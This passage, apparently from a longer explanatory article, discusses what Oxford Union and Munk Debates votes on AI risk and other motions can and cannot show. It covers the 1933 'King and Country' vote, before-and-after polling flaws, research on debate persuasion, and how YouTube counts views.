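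The "non-zero chance" in the headline could mean one in ten or one in a million, so the phrase alone is a poor guide to how worried Clark is. His view on slowing down is more informative. According to the summary at the top of NDTV's report, he urged slower AI development but cited international competition as an obstacle. A critic at the Union might have asked why his own company keeps building AI, and whether it is part of that competition.

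The Altius Society's *The 2026 Altius Conference at Oxford* (2026) advertises a gathering at the Union from 11 to 13 December 2026 on "Crafting the Final Invention, and the World Beyond". The theme again recalls Good's argument, but the organiser is from outside the Union.

Apart from the Megatron debate, three debates on AI definitely took place in the chamber. Their motions were about creative work (2022), education (2025) and inequality (2026), and none concerned extinction or loss of control. Thiel talked about AI and extinction among other subjects, and the 2014 panel may have done so too. The AGI motion would have given the Union a chance to debate the subject itself, if that debate went ahead.

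## What the votes and view counts show, and criticism of the format

Chang reported in *ChatGPT vs Your Tutor* that the freshers who argued that ChatGPT is better than a tutor lost by 17 votes to 52. About 25% of the 69 voters backed the motion. No other AI debate in the chamber seems to have a published result.

### What a division counts

A division counts only the members who came, stayed to the end and voted by choosing a door. Nobody polls them at the start, so the result doesn't show how the speeches changed their minds. The freshers' debate ended 17 to 52. If the audience had arrived split 10 to 59, the speeches won over seven people, but if it had arrived split 30 to 39, they lost thirteen.

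The 69 voters don't represent Oxford students in general, because they chose to attend a Saturday evening debate in which freshers defended a chatbot. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points each way. The audience was also small by the Union's standards. In the November 2024 debate on Israel, 337 people voted, 278 of them for the motion. Some people were ejected that evening, so the count probably left out some of those with the strongest views.

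The result of a close vote can be very misleading about what the voters thought. Cherwell's *Oxford Union would ‘cancel cancel culture’* reports that members split 144 to 144 on that motion, and that the president, Israr Khan, broke the tie in its favour. The headline attributes this view to the whole Union, although half the voters opposed the motion.

Members also vote in full view of their friends. When the House decided by 267 to 33 that a university need not be a "safe space", Cherwell reported long delays at the door marked "Noes". Anyone still undecided could see from the queue which side was winning. The queue probably changes few votes, but a secret ballot would avoid the problem.

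### The 1933 vote

On 9 February 1933 the Oxford Union voted by 275 to 153 that it would "in no circumstances fight for its King and Country". Hitler had become chancellor of Germany ten days earlier. *The 'King and Country' Debate, 1933* (Ceadel, 1979) describes how the story spread until British embassies in Madrid and Santiago were sending worried cables about it to London.

The 1933 debate was ordinary. In 1931 the House had voted, by 79 to 47, that pacifism was the only true form of patriotism. Thompson (1984), in *Atonement, Scapegoats, and the Oxford Debating Society*, cites Ceadel's view that the 1933 result owed most to a fine speech by the philosopher C. E. M. Joad and to a Union convention that "it is good debating that wins votes". If that is right, some of the 275 who voted for the motion were rewarding Joad's performance, and the vote is a less reliable measure than it looks,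 even of opinion in the room.

The reaction made the debate famous. A Daily Telegraph editorial writer planted an anonymous letter in his own paper denouncing the vote. Randolph Churchill, Winston's son, then tried to have the motion struck from the minutes, but lost by 750 votes to 138. Smith writes in *Notable Debates*, an article on the Union's website, that the society also received 275 white feathers, a symbol of cowardice, one for each vote in favour.

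According to Thompson, Italian fascist propaganda inflated the result, first into the unanimous view of students at Oxford and Cambridge, and then into a vote by all British youth. Winston Churchill later wrote that the motion had helped convince Britain's enemies that the country was decadent. Thompson found little support for this. Nobody has shown that Hitler knew of the debate, and Mussolini, who did, had already dismissed Britain because of its falling birth rate.

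The 1933 vote was a poor guide to national opinion. Churchill Archives Centre's *The Oxford Union ‘King and Country’ debate in 1933* points out that Oxford undergraduates came mostly from wealthy families, and that young people often take an extreme position to provoke a reaction. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial national poll with more than 11 million responses, 59% said that other nations should use military force if necessary to stop an aggressor, and 20% said they should not. That wasn't a random sample either, and the question was different, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generation would refuse to fight in any circumstances. Many of the students who voted Aye fought when war came, and some died.

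Some people at the time saw the problem. A report reprinted in Papers Past's *Oxford Sees Red!* said only that the vote reflected the opinion of most members at the meeting, then described the national dismay. *The Oxford Union Debate on War in 1933* (Haapala, 2017) shows that newspapers argued over whom the Union could claim to represent.

The same mistake happened again in 1983, when the House rejected a version of the motion by 416 votes to 187 and a headline read "Oxford Atones". Max Beloff had changed his position, supporting the motion in 1933 and opposing it in 1983, but nearly everyone else in the room was too young to have voted the first time.

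Union votes sometimes favour the same side as the country. Two days before the 1975 referendum on Europe, the Union voted 493 to 92 for staying in, or 84%, compared with 67% nationally. Smith repeats a claim that the televised debate helped sway the public, but the two results alone can't show that.

### A before-and-after vote on AI as an existential threat

The Munk Debates, a series based in Toronto, took up the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

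The organisers polled the audience at the start and found 67% for the motion and 33% against. They also asked whether people were prepared to change their minds, and 92% said yes. At the end the voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first reported a result of 61% to 39%, and a commenter later added the final tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points and names the opposition as winners. (Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* has four points, probably because of rounding.)

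Munk polls the audience before and after a debate, and the side that gains ground wins. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, even though the final vote was 64% to 36% for Bengio and Tegmark. Under the Union's rules, which don't use a first poll, Bengio and Tegmark would have won comfortably.

The result could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for and 330 against. If 83 of the supporters ignored the email and everyone else repeated their first answer, the second result would be 587 to 330, or 64% to 36%. The number of replies is unknown, so this can't be ruled out. Von Wendt, who believes the threat is real, thought the true shift might have been larger, because a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage looked close to a tie.

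Even with perfect turnout, three points is only the net change, so it doesn't show that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, as a press article summary posted by Munk Debates (2023) said. If 13% had left the proposition and 10% had joined it, the swing would also be three points, but nearly a quarter of the audience would have changed sides. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell makes the same point about vote totals in the American series Intelligence Squared, now called Open to Debate.

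Organisers can fix this by linking each person's two votes. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* did this for a debate on whether Western democracy is threatening suicide. Eight per cent of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and the same share switched the other way. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, and most of the people who made up their minds sided with the proposition, which won.

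Undecided people can create an apparent shift even if the arguments have no effect. If an audience is 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, and the undecided choose by tossing a coin, the result is 70% to 30%. Both sides gain ten points, but the opposition's share of people with an opinion rises from 25% to 30%. A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave this as a reason to expect gains for the less popular side. Munk published no undecided figure, so nobody can check whether this happened there.

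The method also favours whichever side starts behind. The economist Bryan Caplan called the system "deeply flawed" on Econlib, even after winning a debate on immigration, because a speaker who starts with no supporters cannot lose any. LeCun and Mitchell could gain up to 67 points but lose at most 33. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *Debating Economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) that if teams are evenly matched on average, opinion should move up after some debates and down after others, with no overall trend. On that view, a small swing in one debate mostly reflects who spoke better that night.

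### Criticism and defence of the format

A vote for or against a motion doesn't show how likely the voter thinks an AI catastrophe is, or when they expect one. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, while LeCun thought it as unlikely as extinction by asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably vote either way, depending on how big a risk they think counts as a threat.

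The speakers' timescales differed too. Bengio thought AI could surpass humans in five to twenty years. Mitchell did not expect this in the foreseeable future, and LeCun thought it possible but was confident that people would keep such systems under control. Mitchell and LeCun were therefore on the same side despite disagreeing about how powerful AI would become, and we cannot tell from a vote for their side which of them persuaded the voter. Estimates of when AI will surpass humans are also easy to confuse with estimates of risk. Von Wendt at first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's probability of catastrophe, and Bengio replied that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI that he had taken from a show of hands at a workshop.

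A defender can answer that the motion is there to start an argument and shouldn't be used to measure anything. Christopher Hollis, in his 1965 history of the Union, thought it good that the young had somewhere to "parade their opinions" in a light-hearted way. The Munk motion did get four prominent researchers to explain in public how likely they thought disaster was. That is a good defence of the speeches, but it gives no reason to rely on the vote.

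Giving each side the same number of speakers is harder to defend on this question, because two against two looks the same whether experts are evenly divided or nineteen in twenty agree. Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022) offers the best reply. It argues that politics is normally one-sided, with American corporations spending $34 on lobbying for every dollar that unions and public interest groups spend, and giving each side the same time corrects for that. This is persuasive when one side is louder because it has more money, but not when more people support it because of the evidence. A chair could deal with much of the problem by telling the audience at the start what surveys of researchers have found.

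Critics also complain that short speeches reward wit, which is common at the Union. Cherwell's *Oxford Union believes populism is a threat to democracy* describes an opening speech full of digs at a rival's failed election campaigns, and a later speaker who produced a rifle bullet as a prop. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, faced eight points of information and accepted none.

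*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence that debate audiences respond to the strength of arguments as well as to style. It used a statistical model to predict the winners of 118 Intelligence Squared debates. Using only features of the speakers' language, such as questions, numbers and emotional words, the model was right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the model also estimated which topics helped each side. Predictions based only on laughter and applause were right 58.5% of the time. People who rated the topics without knowing the results judged 44% of the winners' topics to be strong, compared with 30% of the losers'.

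Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, found that winners got more laughs during the discussion and took up more of the points their opponents had introduced. In a sample checked by hand, debaters usually did this to challenge those points. Audiences therefore seem to like debaters to respond to each other.

Neither result applies directly to the Union. Intelligence Squared gives debaters about half an hour of moderated discussion, whereas a Union speaker can refuse every interruption, as Pelosi did. In Wang and colleagues' model, a "strong" topic is a persuasive one, which can still rest on a false claim.

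The last complaint is that the Union picks guests for their fame. Pelosi's opponents in the populism debate included a former guitarist of Mumford & Sons, and one guest in the ChatGPT debate was an online influencer. In the cancel culture debate, the writer Naomi Wolf used her time to list statistics that supposedly linked COVID-19 vaccines to infertility. Smith answers that students have always been "the heart of each debate", whoever the guests are. He also describes how Malcolm X sat down to long applause in 1964 and his side still lost. Guests can also be both famous and expert, as they were at the Munk Debate. But a famous guest who knows little about AI would take a place from someone who could answer a technical claim, and a student with a week to prepare may not be able to answer it.

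There is less evidence on whether debates leave audiences better informed than on whether they change votes, and neither of the following findings shows what audiences learned. Open to Debate finds from its own polling that audiences change their minds "quite a bit". Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, studied 56 televised election debates and found no sign that they changed how people voted. Voters in an election already know the parties, so a debate on a less familiar subject like AI may have more room to change minds.

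The evidence about debaters is better. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four competitions that assigned sides at random. Before the debates began, debaters had already become more likely to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that it was the stronger one. An hour of debate did not noticeably narrow the gap between the two sides, although debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterward. Spectators have no side to defend and may move closer to agreement, but the study did not test them.

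### What a view count includes

Far more people see a Union debate on YouTube than in the chamber, but a view records only that a video played, not which side the viewer supported. Until August 2026, a view counted only if somebody started the video and watched for a minimum time, which YouTube never published. PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* says the commonly quoted figure of 30 seconds comes from the rules for advertisements.

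Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts automatically because a cursor is resting on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). It now calls a play an "engaged view" if somebody clicked on the video or let it run past the first few seconds. The public view count now includes both engaged views and other plays. According to *How engagement metrics are counted*, YouTube discards some suspicious plays, such as the same video running in several tabs, but counts some plays of videos shown as paid advertisements.

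Older videos kept their totals when the rule changed, so comparisons across that date are unreliable. This applies to the two uploads of Susan Abulhawa's disputed speech, because views of the first were counted under the old rule and views of the restored one under the new rule.

A view count also doesn't show how long people watched. Someone who watches two and a half hours of debate and someone who scrolls past after a second each add one view. It doesn't measure agreement either, since a person who watches a speech on AI risk to mock it adds as much to the count as a person who is convinced by it. The Union often posts the reply to a speech separately, so the speech's view count doesn't show how many viewers also heard the reply.

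### AI pictures in the term card

The Union has also advertised its debates with AI-generated pictures in its term card. Cherwell's *‘Expolwed!’* called the pictures "shamefully lazy" and argued that they replaced work by human artists, which it said conflicted with the president's welcome message praising the Union as a space for free speech. The article's title comes from a misspelt sign in the picture for the cancel-culture debate, which also showed a man surrounded by deformed pointing fingers and distorted phone screens.

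It is an opinion piece. Its complaint about free speech is a stretch, since using a bad picture doesn't silence anyone. But it is fair to call the Union careless, because anyone who looked closely at the picture would have noticed the nonsense word "expolwed". The Union did not respond to Cherwell's request for comment.
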